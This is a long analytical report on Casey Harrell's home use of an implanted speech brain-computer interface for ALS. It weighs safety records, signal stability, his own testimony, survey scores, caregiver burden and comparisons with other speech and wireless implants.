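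The responses to cursor direction did not last as long as the ability to decode them. For eight of 11 arrays, the correlation between days stayed above 0.6 within a month. Correlation resembles cosine similarity but subtracts each day's average first, so a shared increase doesn't count as agreement. Harrell's cosine similarities above 0.6 after 18 months therefore don't prove that his signals were many times more stable.

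Six of the 14 participants had ALS, so their arrays provide some evidence on whether the disease weakens the signal. Hahn and colleagues could track decoding over time in three of them with useful signals, and saw no apparent decline. But none of the six had lost all voluntary movement, so the results provide little evidence about the last stage of the disease.

### Harrell's operation and recovery

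Opening the skull and pushing electrodes into the brain can cause bleeding, a stroke, swelling or seizures. An injury could also have taken away what remained of Harrell's own voice, because his arrays went into the area that controls speech.

Card and colleagues report no serious adverse events from his surgery. Minor ones included pain at the incision and a temporary increase in the muscle spasms he had already had for months. His speech was no worse immediately after the operation, and the severity of his dysarthria remained stable over the eight months covered by the first paper.

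Less information is available about his later health. Neither the *Peer Review File* nor the supplementary information to the new paper lists adverse events for the longer period. The team acknowledges it did not systematically assess long-term wear on the device. Harrell's continued use of the implant makes a disabling complication unlikely, but it doesn't rule out skin problems or other minor events.

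### BrainGate's safety record

The main evidence on longer-term risk comes from the same 14 people whose electrodes Hahn and colleagues studied. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) reports their adverse events through the end of 2021. Harrell joined the trial later, so he is not included.

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
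| Time with an implant | 12,203 days, or 33.4 person-years |
| Adverse events of any kind | 342 |
| Events unrelated to the device | 274 |
| Device-related events | 68 |
| Serious device-related events | 6 |
| Infections inside the skull | 0 |
| Removals for safety reasons | 0 |

On average, there were about two device-related events per person-year (one person living with an implant for one year) and one serious event every five and a half person-years. The number of device-related events per participant ranged from none to 17, and the participant with 17 had a quarter of the total.

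About half of the device-related events (35 of 68) involved irritation or other changes in the skin around the incision or the pedestal. The pedestals pass through the skin, so infection is possible for as long as they remain. One participant developed a local skin infection, which cleared up with antibiotic tablets. Many of the other skin problems came from cleaning the site too vigorously, and stopped after staff retrained the caregivers. Harrell's wife cleans the skin around his pedestals as part of her daily routine.

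The most alarming events were seizures. Two participants had them four days after surgery. Both had previous brain injuries, and neither had received a full course of preventive medication, which the trial now gives for a week after the operation. A third participant had been using his implant for more than 18 months when he developed prolonged seizures that did not respond to the usual drugs. Doctors never found the cause, but the seizures appeared to start in the temporal lobe, away from the array. He returned to the research about four months later. Another participant developed a blood clot in the lungs while he was off his blood thinners for the surgery, and recovered after restarting them.

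Six participants died while enrolled, all from their underlying diseases. Rubin and colleagues found no permanent increases in disability caused by the device.

The BrainGate researchers consider the implant's safety record comparable to that of deep brain stimulators, which doctors already implant to treat movement disorders. In large studies of those devices, 3% to 5% of patients developed infections, and surgeons had to remove hardware in up to half of those cases. But BrainGate's study is too small to show that its implant is equally safe. If each participant had a 5% chance of a deep infection, there would still be about an even chance of seeing none among 14 people. Zero deep infections in 33.4 person-years is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% a year.

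The record also doesn't fully match Harrell's situation, because each of the 14 participants had one or two arrays and he has four. More arrays mean more places where electrodes could damage a blood vessel, and more to take out if he ever wants the implant removed.

Surgeons removed arrays from five participants at the end of their time in the trial, usually without problems. In one woman, a piece of tissue about five millimeters across and one millimeter thick, including some of the brain's surface, came away with the array. She went home the next day with no apparent harm. In another participant, surgeons judged it unsafe to remove all of the reference wires, and a later scan suggested that a short piece might have remained.

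A fault that causes no injury can still be serious for someone who depends on the implant. Xing and colleagues argue that losing a function the person relies on is a safety problem if the loss could cause significant harm or leave them without a workable alternative. BrainGate's totals don't include losses of this kind. Rubin and colleagues describe the broken connections and the blow to the headboard but don't count either loss of signal as an adverse event.

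## What Harrell reports about his life and work

Harrell writes in the essay that he "cannot fathom" his life without the implant, so a loss of signal would matter a great deal to him. The logs record how many hours he used it, but only he can explain what it changed for him. He has described this in written answers to the team's questions, the essay, interviews and surveys. Much of this testimony reached the public through the researchers, whom he now considers friends, and he says he wants other people with ALS to get the same technology.

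### Messages, calls and an assistant

Harrell gives the fullest account of his routine in answers he emailed to the team, which Card published in the supplementary information. On a typical day he sends 20 to 30 one-line messages by text, email, Slack and Signal, and two or three longer ones. Sometimes he writes in a shared document or spreadsheet instead. He joins a few calls each workday, and in the evenings and on weekends he sees friends and family or calls them. Since he rarely leaves home, he also shops and manages his money online. Everything takes him longer, but he says he uses his computer basically the same way he did before the disease.

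Messages make up a small share of what he says. He averaged about 412 entries on each day he used the system (183,060 entries over 444 days). Even if each of his longer messages took ten entries, all his messages would account for only about one entry in seven. Some of the remaining entries are repeated attempts at a difficult word, but most are probably conversation.

Harrell also uses the system to direct his assistant and give him feedback. Before the implant, he depended on an assistant to translate for him, and by 2023 even that person had trouble understanding him.

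The people who built the system wrote the questions, and Harrell knew this. His answer about how often he manages to correct a sentence begins, "I think I know what you are looking for here." He then gave an estimate no higher than the success rate in the logs, so at least on this point he didn't exaggerate to please them.

### Family and friends

Harrell's favorite time of day is when his daughter gets home from school, especially if she brings a friend and the house is loud. He used to need near silence while someone worked out a small part of what he wanted to say. According to Harrell and Card, he can now read his daughter a book, help with a problem at school and do "the silly stuff", which he also considers important. The family plays Wordle together.

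Harrell's daughter can't remember a time when he could talk naturally. In a statement to UC Davis Health, he says he enjoys showing her what he used to sound like and watching his wife's eyes when she hears the voice.

In an extract from a *Nature* news story, published in Human Progress' *At home brain implant gives man with motor neuron disease*, Harrell also says he is now back in touch with friends and relatives who had been "too shy or too afraid to come over" because they might not understand him. If so, the implant has done more than speed up his communication, because these people had been avoiding conversations with him altogether.

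In a television report quoted in Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface helps patient speak*, Harrell compared being unable to communicate to being trapped. When Scientific American asked him in 2024 how the technology had benefited him, he replied, "How long do you have?" In a more recent video, quoted in Cassella's *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (2026), he credited the technology with keeping him "tethered to my life as a human being".

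There is little reason to doubt Harrell's account. The details are specific, and he used the system on 92% of days once he and his care partners could start it themselves. One of the paper's referees inferred from the amount of use alone that he was getting "significant value" from it. But his other options were a head mouse and an interpreter, each giving him fewer than seven correct words a minute, so his heavy use shows only that he prefers the implant to two slow alternatives.

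Some of the benefit may also come from taking part in the project. Harrell told the team that even a tiny improvement to the system affects his mood and his day. Someone using a finished product, without engineers who text back and add features every few weeks, would not get that benefit.

### What he would change

Besides a portable, wireless system, Harrell wants one that turns brain signals directly into a voice. For now, he has to finish a sentence as text before anyone hears it. A listener who isn't watching the screen doesn't know what he is saying until the voice plays, and by then the conversation may have moved on.

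Harrell also reported trouble with very short sentences, which probably affects him more than it seems, because people answer many questions in three words or fewer. If a visitor asks whether he wants the window open, "not right now" is a natural reply but hard to decode. He can make himself understood by saying more than he needs to, but that takes effort.

Harrell told the team that "being able to fully communicate to people is a dream" and that they were not there yet. He finds his daily routine with the implant a little boring to describe, which he considers a good sign in a product. He also thinks it works well enough that people with ALS should have access to it now. His experience is good evidence that someone in his position might want the implant, but regulators would also need to know how often it works and how often it causes harm, which one user's experience can't show.

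### The surveys

The team also asked Harrell to score the system. Peracha and colleagues published the results in the proceedings of CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. They used three questionnaires, with sessions six months apart:

| Questionnaire | What it covers | Sessions | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal use task evaluation | Writing email | 3 | How frustrating is it to use email with the system? |
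| Assistive technology assessment | The system as a whole | 3 | How independent are you when using it? |
| User-centered design questionnaire | The interface | 2 | Is the layout intuitive? |

Harrell answered each question on a scale from 1 to 5 and could add comments. His average score was between 4 and 5 on all but two questions. He rated his independence while using the system at 5 and 4, and commented that he "can do it all by myself" once a care partner has set it up.

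The two exceptions concern his reliance on caregivers. On a five-point scale, his ratings averaged 2.3 for completing tasks and 1 for setup, which means he gave setup the lowest score every time.

Peracha and colleagues must have reversed the scale for these two numbers so that higher is always better. Otherwise, a low score for reliance would mean that he hardly needs anyone, but they treat the setup score as a sign of low independence. That is clearly right, since he can't connect himself. They presumably also reversed the scale for the question about frustration, since a score of 4 or 5 would otherwise mean that he found email very frustrating.

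If the scale was also reversed for the question about completing tasks, a score of 2.3 implies that he still needed a fair amount of help, which seems to conflict with his comment about doing everything himself. He may have been thinking of tasks away from the computer, or of the earlier months, when he needed a care partner to recalibrate the eye tracker. Or he may have read the question literally and meant that he needed little help. The main finding of high independence depends on the other questions, but this one is the most directly about getting things done.

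Peracha and colleagues note that Harrell remained satisfied even though the system changed a great deal between sessions, and suggest that working with him on the design helped. It may have helped, but his scores can't show whether he liked the later versions more than the first, because they started near 5 and had almost no room to rise. The published scores also cover only the BCI, not his head mouse or his life before surgery.

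None of the three is a standard quality-of-life questionnaire, which would ask about things like mood, relationships and physical comfort. Researchers could have given him one before the operation and every six months afterward, then compared his answers with those of other people at a similar stage of ALS. Neither the interface study nor the *Peer Review File* reports such a measure. This gap is common, as Brannigan (2024) found that studies of implantable BCIs mainly evaluate engineering outcomes.

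### A system built around one user

Harrell helped design the system he was rating. Peracha and colleagues call their method co-design, in which the user works with the developers throughout instead of testing a finished product. Harrell told the researchers what he needed, based on his daily use, and they suggested ways to provide it. They installed working versions directly in his home, watched how he used them and revised them. They shared documents with him and held longer design sessions, in addition to their regular check-ins and text messages.

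Many of the resulting features solve problems that would be hard to foresee in a laboratory:

- Since day 361, the screen has displayed recent sentences so that people talking with Harrell can keep up with the topic.
- On day 484, the team added sound effects triggered by keywords, a filter for bad language and a way to turn off speech detection.
- Since day 565, he has had a full on-screen keyboard for text that is difficult to speak, such as a web address or a password.
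- On day 668, he gained a panel for controlling his own computer's cursor with his eyes.

Harrell helped design the system, so his feedback is unusually well informed. A volunteer who tried it for an afternoon would be unlikely to notice that it needed a separate rating for one wrong word. But people tend to think well of things they helped to make. The third questionnaire also asked whether he felt his feedback influenced new features, and a high score on that question reflects his relationship with the team more than the device.

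Peracha and colleagues believe that Harrell's independence came from personalization as well as accurate decoding. They have not tested this directly, because the decoder was improving over the same period and nobody tried a standard interface for comparison. If they are right, another user might be less satisfied with Harrell's version, even with equally good brain signals. The team's software keeps the interface separate from the rest of the system, so engineers could build a different one for someone else. The researchers acknowledge that working as closely with every user as they did with Harrell may not be feasible once there are many.

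### Did he keep a full-time job?

The claim about Harrell's work is the least clear. The passages quoted in the *Peer Review File* include the paper's phrase "maintaining full-time employment" but don't name his employer or give his hours. HotHardware's headline, *Brain Chip Implant Enables Paralyzed ALS Patient To Speak And Work Again*, and Brandman's remark about Harrell going back to work both imply that he had stopped, although the HotHardware article says he maintained a job. The university was more cautious, saying in its release only that the system is "supporting employment".

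Harrell himself writes, "I am consulting part time after a long career in climate advocacy".

According to Blackrock Neurotech, Harrell campaigned as a student at Duke University in the late 1990s for Nike to disclose conditions in its supply chain. At Greenpeace he led campaigns for Apple and other technology companies to use renewable energy, and he later pressed large asset managers to treat climate change as a financial risk. He kept campaigning after his diagnosis, and told Bloomberg Green in 2021 that it had put him "on the ALS clock". He was evidently still earning a living in 2023, because he was afraid of losing his livelihood when he considered joining the trial.

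*A man silenced by paralysis got his ‘voice’ back, thanks to AI*, a Science News Explores article on the 2024 results, is the first report of Harrell's work after the operation. It describes him as still working as a climate activist and using the system to talk with coworkers.

| Period | Reported work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, before surgery | Still had a livelihood to lose | Harrell and Card |
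| Around the 2024 paper | Still a climate activist, with coworkers | Science News Explores |
| Study period, to mid-2025 | Full-time employment | *Peer Review File*, Peracha and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Part-time consulting | Harrell and Card |

The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that he worked full time during the study and cut back afterward. The data end about a year before the essay appeared, so he had plenty of time to change his hours. He may also have moved to part-time work earlier, since the evidence for the full-time job is weak. Peracha and colleagues repeat the claim, but they cite a 2024 UC Davis Health item, which can't establish what he was doing in 2025.

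Other evidence doesn't settle the date. His emailed answers, written after the new speech decoder arrived on day 602, mention a "work week" with daily calls, so he was probably still working regularly when he wrote them. The *Nature* story reports that the implant lets him "continue his job working in climate advocacy", which sounds like the same job as before. It also quotes him saying that the implant has allowed him to "keep working and earn money and insurance for my family". In the United States, health insurance often comes with a salaried job, so the remark fits full-time employment better than part-time consulting, but he could have been looking back over the previous three years.

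The implant can't have been Harrell's main way of working at first. Until day 281, he averaged only about eight hours a week on the system, including conversations with his family. He could send decoded text to his own computer from day 147, but he couldn't control its cursor with the home system until day 358, about a year after surgery. Harrell writes that he needed a computer mouse to work independently. If he had a full-time job throughout, he must have done much of that first year's work in other ways, such as with his head mouse and his assistant's help.

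Harrell says the implant allowed him to keep working, and his statement is the best evidence for that effect. It is also plausible, because his speech had become almost unintelligible and his work depended on persuading people. After day 281, the system was on for an average of about 61 hours a week, easily enough for a full-time job. The published logs don't separate work from other uses, so they are consistent with his claim but don't confirm it. No one knows how long he could have kept working without the implant.

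Harrell also kept a job he already had, which is different from getting a new one. He had more than two decades of experience and contacts, and many of the people he worked with presumably knew him before he lost his voice. He could work from his desk over video and email. Someone applying for a first job with the same implant would have to persuade an employer to accept slow replies, occasional wrong words and a device that can't leave the house. Harrell may have found new clients through his consulting, which would be closer to getting a new job, but he would have found them because of his earlier career.

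### The people who connect him

Harrell can use the system independently only after someone else sets it up each day. He writes that his wife, Levana Saxon, "does a lot of unpaid labor" to support him, including the morning setup. At about 20 minutes a day, setup on the 364 days he used the system after the change in permission would have taken around 120 hours, not counting time spent removing the equipment or fixing problems. The published accounts don't specify how Saxon and other care partners divided this work.

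The implant may also save his family work. Harrell can manage his own finances and shopping, give his assistant clear instructions and do some of the parenting. He writes that he can now "shift some of the burden" from his wife. An hour in which he helps with a school problem could matter far more to the family than the 20 minutes it took to connect him. But this is his account, and his wife might describe her burden differently.

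One of the paper's referees asked for the caregivers' views on ease of use, training and the effect on daily life. The team replied that it had talked with the caregivers informally many times and that they were "very happy with the system". It had not recorded those conversations, and it would not have had permission to publish them because the caregivers are not enrolled in the trial.

The care partners' happiness is plausible, but their informal remarks to the researchers are weak evidence about the burden on them. A care partner may not want to complain about cleaning pedestals every morning to the people who just gave her husband his voice back. Researchers could use a confidential survey to find out how much time care partners spend on the equipment, how often it interrupts their own work or sleep, and whether they can be away for a day without Harrell losing his voice. The team hopes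 to change its protocol, or set up a separate one, to collect care partners' views in future studies.

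## Evidence from other people and other implants

Harrell's results may depend partly on factors specific to him, such as where his electrodes ended up or how far ALS has damaged his motor cortex. Only a few other people have received speech implants, and each team has tested them differently. These tests are good evidence that speech decoding can work for other people, but weaker evidence that they could rely on it all day at home.

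### Speech implants in other people

The closest comparison is Pat Bennett, the first BrainGate2 participant with published speech results. Her ALS began in the brainstem, so she lost intelligible speech while she could still move around, dress herself and type with her fingers (Goldman, 2023, *Brain implants, software guide speech-disabled person’s intended words to computer screen*). In March 2022 a Stanford surgeon implanted four arrays of 64 electrodes each, two in each of two speech-related regions of her brain. She then repeated 260 to 480 sentences per session over about 25 sessions of roughly four hours each.

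Her results appeared in 2023 in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*. The system got 9.1% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% wrong with 125,000 words, at 62 words a minute. As far as the team knew, nobody had decoded speech from such a large vocabulary before. Frank Willett, one of the lead researchers, told Goldman that the system was "not an actual device people can use in everyday life".

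Harrell's system did better almost from the start. On his second day, after 473 training sentences, it got 9.8% of words wrong with a vocabulary of the same size. Two cases aren't enough to establish why, but several differences may have contributed. All four of his arrays are in the precentral gyrus, while only two of Bennett's were in the matching region. He also spoke about half as fast in the 2024 tests as she did, and his team could build on what hers had learned.

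Bennett's recordings give some reason to expect success in other people. Signals for the different speech muscles were mixed, so a small patch of cortex carried information about all of them. If the signals were in separate patches, four small arrays would be much more likely to miss some of them. The detailed patterns for phonemes had also survived years of paralysis.

A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has used electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from a sheet of electrodes on the brain's surface. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of thousands of neurons. One participant, whom the team calls Bravo-3, lost her speech to a brainstem stroke at age 30. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review, gives her 2023 result as a median of 78 words a minute, with 25% of words wrong. The system also produced a synthetic voice and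 moved an avatar's face on a screen.

The newest result with full sentences comes from a Shanghai team, which announced it in November 2026 without publishing a paper. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) describes a woman with ALS, surnamed Li, whose husband could understand only about a fifth of what she said. In September 2026, surgeons gave her two wireless implants with 256 channels each. One records signals for moving the mouth and tongue, and the other records signals for tone, which distinguishes Mandarin words such as *mā* ("mother") and *mà* ("scold"). A single decoder combines the two streams, and a large language model helps resolve ambiguous words.

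The table compares these results with Harrell's. It also includes results from Bravo-6, a man with ALS in the UCSF study *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* (Brosler, Liu and colleagues, 2026). All the figures come from research tests, not daily life.

| User | Cause | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Accuracy | Speed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
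| Bennett | ALS | 256, in the cortex | 125,000 words | 76.2% of words | 62 words |
| Bravo-3 | Stroke | 253, on the surface | | 75% of words | 78 words |
| Harrell, aloud | ALS | 256, in the cortex | 125,000 words | 99.2% of words | 31 words |
| Harrell, silent | ALS | 256, in the cortex | 125,000 words | 96.5% of words | 50 words |
| Li, aloud | ALS | 512, in the cortex | Any Chinese character | Over 95% of characters | 80 characters |
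| Li, silent | ALS | 512, in the cortex | Any Chinese character | Over 90% of characters | 110 characters |
| Bravo-6 | ALS | 253, on the surface | 10 phrases | 70% of phrases | |

Bennett and Bravo-3 were faster than Harrell, but their systems made far more mistakes. Speed multiplied by accuracy is similar for the three, at about 47 correct words a minute for Bennett, just under 60 for Bravo-3 and 48 for Harrell's silent speech. But a listener needs whole sentences, and Harrell's would be fully correct much more often. If errors fell at random, a ten-word sentence would have no mistakes about 7% of the time for Bennett, 6% for Bravo-3 and 70% for Harrell. Real errors cluster, so the real percentages would be higher, but the difference would still be large.

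Silent speech was faster but less accurate for both Li and Harrell, so this trade-off is less likely to be a quirk of Harrell's brain or decoder. Li's accuracy figures come from an announcement made after little more than a month of training, so they don't show whether her system will last.

Other surface implants have worked with much smaller vocabularies. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, another review, describes a person with ALS who controlled computer programs with six spoken commands for three months without needing to recalibrate the decoder. A decoder that separates only six commands can tolerate signal changes that would make one that separates 39 phonemes fail. In other work from Johns Hopkins University, Angrick, Luo and colleagues (2024) turned the brain signals of a person with ALS into audible words, though each word played only after a delay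 (*Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface*).

Results in Mandarin also varied widely before Li. According to Inside BCI, a wireless implant that sits outside the brain's tough outer membrane reached 52% accuracy on a limited set of words in a 67-year-old woman with ALS. A study with temporary surface electrodes in a woman with epilepsy used only five sentences. Its decoder got 61.5% of characters right from brain signals alone and 73.1% with a language model. These studies differ in electrode type, vocabulary and illness, so they can't establish that electrodes inside the cortex are better, but they do show that success with one speech implant doesn't guarantee success with another.

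### Decoding speech and gestures together

Harrell has trouble steering his cursor while he talks, and the UCSF team has studied a similar problem. Brosler and colleagues tested whether one surface implant could decode speech and gestures at the same time. Bravo-1r, a man who had a brainstem stroke at 20, had five phrases and four gestures to choose from, and Bravo-6 had ten of each. Bravo-6 tried to say a phrase aloud while imagining a gesture such as a wave. The phrase appeared as text, and a full-body avatar made the gesture.

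Each participant's system had a speech decoder and a gesture decoder, and each decoder had to produce no output when he was using only the other. At first the researchers trained both to recognize rest from recordings in which the men did nothing. The decoders then mistook speech for a gesture, or a gesture for speech, in a median of 31% of trials for Bravo-6 and 76% for Bravo-1r. The researchers then added speech-only recordings to the gesture decoder's examples of rest, and gesture-only recordings to the speech decoder's. The median rate of false detections fell to zero for both men.

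The decoders also had to be trained on attempts to speak and gesture at the same time. When the team trained them only on speech or gestures alone, they missed 15% of Bravo-6's combined attempts and 35% of Bravo-1r's, classifying them as rest. Adding combined attempts to the training data cut these rates to 1% and 4.5%. Bravo-6's decoders did about as well on pairs of speech and gesture that had not appeared together in training, so the training data did not need to include every combination.

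Brosler and colleagues point out that in earlier studies with electrodes inside the cortex, including the one on Harrell's cursor, researchers had not trained decoders on combined attempts. They suggest that this training might help with those implants too. Harrell's team could test this by having him talk during some rounds of the cursor calibration game.

The study's live accuracy was modest. When Bravo-6 attempted a phrase and a gesture at once, the system identified 70% of phrases and 66% of gestures, compared with about 9% by guessing. On stored recordings, it had identified 77.5% and 68.8%. The researchers worked in the participants' homes, but they chose the tasks and set the vocabulary, so the participants were not using the system independently. Bravo-3 had withdrawn from the trial before the tests with the full-body avatar began, which suggests that Harrell's willingness to keep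 going for years may not be typical.

### An earlier case of independent use at home

Hanneke de Bruijne, a Dutch woman with ALS, used a brain implant at home without researchers before Harrell did. She received it in October 2015, when she was 58 and had almost no voluntary movement left. Nick Ramsey, one of the researchers, said she could control a computer at home "without any help from researchers" (Mozes, 2016, *Brain implant lets 'Locked-in' ALS patient communicate*). She used the implant to spell two letters a minute.

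Her implant detected only one kind of command. When she briefly tried to move her right hand, a pair of electrodes on the surface of her brain picked up a change in electrical activity, and software turned the change into a click. She could use clicks to choose letters or call a caregiver. The electrodes were connected to a transmitter under the skin of her chest, which sent the signals to an antenna on her clothes. She therefore needed no socket in her skull, unlike Harrell, who was given two when he had his surgery eight years later.

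*Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) follows the woman's use of her implant until it ended. She started using it independently seven months after surgery and continued for almost seven years. At first she used it only outdoors, where her eye tracker worked badly. As her eye movements weakened, she used the implant more, and from the fall of 2019 she no longer used the eye tracker. After the team added a night mode in September 2020, she had access to the system 20 to 24 hours a day for 11 months.

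By then she mostly used it to call a caregiver, who asked yes-or-no questions that she answered with the corner of her mouth. This was probably faster than spelling, and dry eyes often made the screen hard to see. But it depended on her mouth movements as well as the implant, and when those movements became hard to read, caregivers could no longer tell why she had called, or whether she had meant to. She stopped using the implant in March 2023 and soon lost the last of her voluntary movement.

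To look for the cause, the researchers recorded from the electrodes during their visits while she tried to tap her fingers and, separately, while her hand was stroked with a brush. The response to the brush stayed easy to detect until the end of home use, but the response to attempted tapping was reliable for five years and then weakened until it had almost no relation to what she was trying to do. Broken electrodes should have lost both signals, so the hardware was probably not the cause.

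Brain scans showed that in the half of her brain without electrodes, tissue filled 85% of the measured space in 2015 and 72% in 2023, a drop more than four times the average for healthy aging. Vansteensel and colleagues think ALS was the most likely cause of the failure. They also consider it possible that she found it harder to concentrate, or that her thinking had declined.

This is the best available evidence on what may eventually happen to Harrell, and some of it is encouraging. De Bruijne's disease was much further advanced when she started, and her implant still worked for years. Part of her signal loss probably came from a growing gap between her shrinking brain and the electrodes attached to her skull. Harrell's electrodes are in his cortex, so they may be less vulnerable to this. But better electrodes won't help if the neurons that direct his speech muscles die. He also needs much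 more detailed signals than she did, so his system could fail earlier in the decline. Bravo-6 has already had a milder problem with brain shrinkage. His brain shifted after the operation, probably because ALS had shrunk it, so the team can't be sure exactly where his electrodes are.

Some ability to communicate can survive even complete paralysis. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* describes a man with ALS who could no longer move any muscle at will and had two 64-electrode arrays in his motor cortex. By listening to sounds that reflected how fast his neurons were firing, he learned to change that rate to choose letters one at a time. He was not attempting speech, so the case doesn't show whether a speech decoder could still work at that stage.

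Harrell's case was new because he had a fast system with a full vocabulary at home, where a care partner could switch it on in the morning and leave him to talk. Researchers had mostly confined high-performance systems to highly controlled settings, according to Nature Asia. De Bruijne already had independence at home in 2016, and she used her implant for longer than Harrell used his. His records also include ratings of most sentences, while de Bruijne asked the team not to log what she wrote or how accurate the system was at home.

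### Turning brain signals directly into a voice

Brain-to-voice decoding, which Harrell has asked for, skips the text. The decoder continuously estimates how the user's voice should sound, and a synthesizer plays the sound immediately. UC Davis researchers published a version in 2025, and the review *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* puts its delay at under 10 milliseconds. With the text system, Harrell typically waits 1.8 seconds after a sentence ends before he can play it.

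The delay is short enough that the user hears himself while he is speaking and can adjust, as people normally do. The system also decoded how fast he was trying to talk and some of his intonation, so he could make a statement sound like a question. This was possible because activity in the precentral gyrus reflects how he is trying to say a word as well as which word it is. The system produced little unwanted sound when he coughed or when other people talked nearby. The neuroscientist who led the work won a 2026 prize for AI-accelerated research, according to Luciano's *Researcher honored for AI brain implant that helps restore speech in ALS*.

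The disadvantage is that a language model can't correct a sound after the loudspeaker has played it. If the decoder's output is slightly closer to "pill" when Harrell means "bill", the listener will probably hear "pill" or something between the two.

A voice decoder's mistakes may be easier to notice, though. The text system can turn an error into a fluent sentence that Harrell never intended. A badly decoded sound is more likely to come out slurred, so the listener can ask him to repeat it. A voice decoder also doesn't need a dictionary, so in principle it could let him say an unusual name or hum a tune.

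A voice decoder is also harder to train. It needs a target sound for every moment, and Harrell's own unclear speech can't be used as that target, whereas the text decoder can learn from a sentence without knowing when he attempted each phoneme.

In November 2026, the UC Davis researchers had new results to present at the Society for Neuroscience conference in Washington. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes two people, one of them a 46-year-old man with ALS whose brain signals the system translated directly into intelligible speech. He is probably Harrell, although Harrell was already 47 in June, so the age may date from the time of the recordings. According to the newspaper's AI-generated summary, the delay was 10 milliseconds and his words were 94% intelligible.

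The 94% came from a reanalysis, in which researchers ran a newer decoder on stored brain recordings, whereas the 2025 system had produced its voice live. Reanalysis is a fair way to compare decoders, but live results can differ because the user hears the output as he speaks, and a wrong sound may make him hesitate or change how he speaks. Bravo-6's phrase accuracy was 7.5 points lower live than on stored recordings, though some of that gap could be due to chance.

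The 94% figure also depends on how the researchers tested intelligibility, which isn't in the summary. Listeners who choose the right sentence from a short list will score much higher than listeners who have to write down what they hear. Even if the figure comes from the stricter test, about one word in 17 would be unintelligible.

The other person, a 58-year-old trained singer with ALS whom the researchers call T21, used the implant to sing a musical scale. Her label resembles Harrell's, T15, so she is probably also in BrainGate2. According to the summary, she cried with joy, which suggests but doesn't confirm that she heard her voice live. If she did, the system could follow changes in intended pitch in a second person. A scale is an easy test because everyone knows which note comes next. In a better test, she would sing randomly chosen melodies, and listeners who didn't know them would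 write down the notes.

Experts quoted in the story said the field still needs real-time tests and fully implantable systems. Real-time tests would show whether brain-to-voice decoding is clear enough for conversation. Until it is, a user might want both methods, with the direct voice for quick replies and the text system for anything that must be exact.

### Speed compared with eye tracking and ordinary talk

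Most people who lose their speech to ALS will not have a brain implant. The review *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* notes that eye-tracking devices are more widely used and easier to obtain. They need no surgery, but they stop working for people who lose control of their eyes, as de Bruijne did.

The Shanghai team estimates that eye tracking and systems that record brain activity through the scalp usually produce fewer than 40 characters a minute. If those characters are letters, that is fewer than eight English words a minute, using Goldman's conversion of five characters to a word. In the grid test, Harrell used his eyes to make about 30 net selections a minute on the large squares, which would be six words a minute if each selection were a letter. His actual typing speed could be higher with word prediction, or lower if he had to search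 for small or unfamiliar keys.

| Method | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | About 160 |
| Bravo-3's speech implant | 78 |
| Bennett's speech implant | 62 |
| Harrell's speech implant, personal use | 56 |
| Implant decoding imagined handwriting, 2021 | 18 |
| Eye tracking, Shanghai team's estimate | Under 8, if characters are letters |
| Harrell's head mouse | 6.3 correct words |
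| De Bruijne's implant | About 0.4 |

By these figures, Harrell speaks at about a third of ordinary speed and at least seven times as fast as he could probably type with his eyes. When the text has to be perfect and he stops to correct a sentence, his speed falls to about 17 words a minute, which is still more than twice the estimate for eye tracking.

The eye-tracking estimate is the weakest number in the table because it comes from a team promoting an alternative. If the team meant Chinese characters, eye tracking would be considerably faster than eight words a minute, since most Mandarin words have only one or two characters. In a direct comparison, Harrell would compose the same messages by voice and by eye, with his preferred keyboard and word prediction, and his times would include corrections.

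*Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation* also reports that brain-computer interfaces have been more accurate than eye tracking and easier to use. That finding is too general to guide a patient. De Bruijne's implant was slower than any ordinary eye tracker, and Harrell selects large buttons faster with his eyes than with his neural cursor. The case for surgery is strongest for fast speech and for people whose eyes are failing.

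### Wireless implants and the route to patients

Every speech implant described here is still experimental. Companies are trying to turn the technology into a product that sits entirely under the skin, which would remove the pedestals and the risk of infection around them.

The best-documented US effort is by Paradromics, a company in Austin, Texas. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin an early feasibility study, a small first trial of whether a device is safe and works well enough to develop further. Brandman, who put in Harrell's implant, leads the three-site study, so it draws on much of the same experience.

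The first participant, a Michigan woman in her 60s with a motor neuron disease, received the implant in June 2026. Her speech is severely impaired, though her husband can often understand her. In September the company announced that she had used the system to answer open-ended questions and to talk with her grandchildren on the phone. Her first free sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say."

The company did not give an overall accuracy or speed. It quoted three sentences, totaling 27 words, that the system decoded without a mistake. If each word had a 76% chance of being right, as in Bennett's tests, all three sentences would be perfect less than once in a thousand tries. At 95%, they would be perfect about one time in four. The sentences would be fairly good evidence of high accuracy if picked at random, but a company naturally quotes its best examples.

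StairMed, the company in China that makes Li's implants, plans to enroll four people with speech disorders in a trial and follow each for a year. Its implant for controlling movement is further along. According to Inside BCI, StairMed has finished enrolling people in a registration trial of that device, the last step before the company can apply to sell it. Approval of the movement implant could give doctors and regulators more experience with the hardware, but it would not show that the speech system works.

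Wireless speech implants are harder to build than de Bruijne's because they have to send far more data. Her clicks came from one or two pairs of electrodes, while Harrell's equipment takes about 7.7 million voltage readings a second. But his speech decoder needs only 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds, or 25,600 a second. An implant that calculated those numbers itself would have to send only one three-hundredth as many, but it would do more computing and produce more heat inside the body.

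De Bruijne's experience also shows a drawback of fully implanted devices. In 2020 surgeons had to replace her transmitter with one that had a full battery, because her team expected replacements to become unavailable. Someone can repair Harrell's computers by opening the cart, but a user with the electronics under the skin may need another operation and will depend on the manufacturer to keep making parts.

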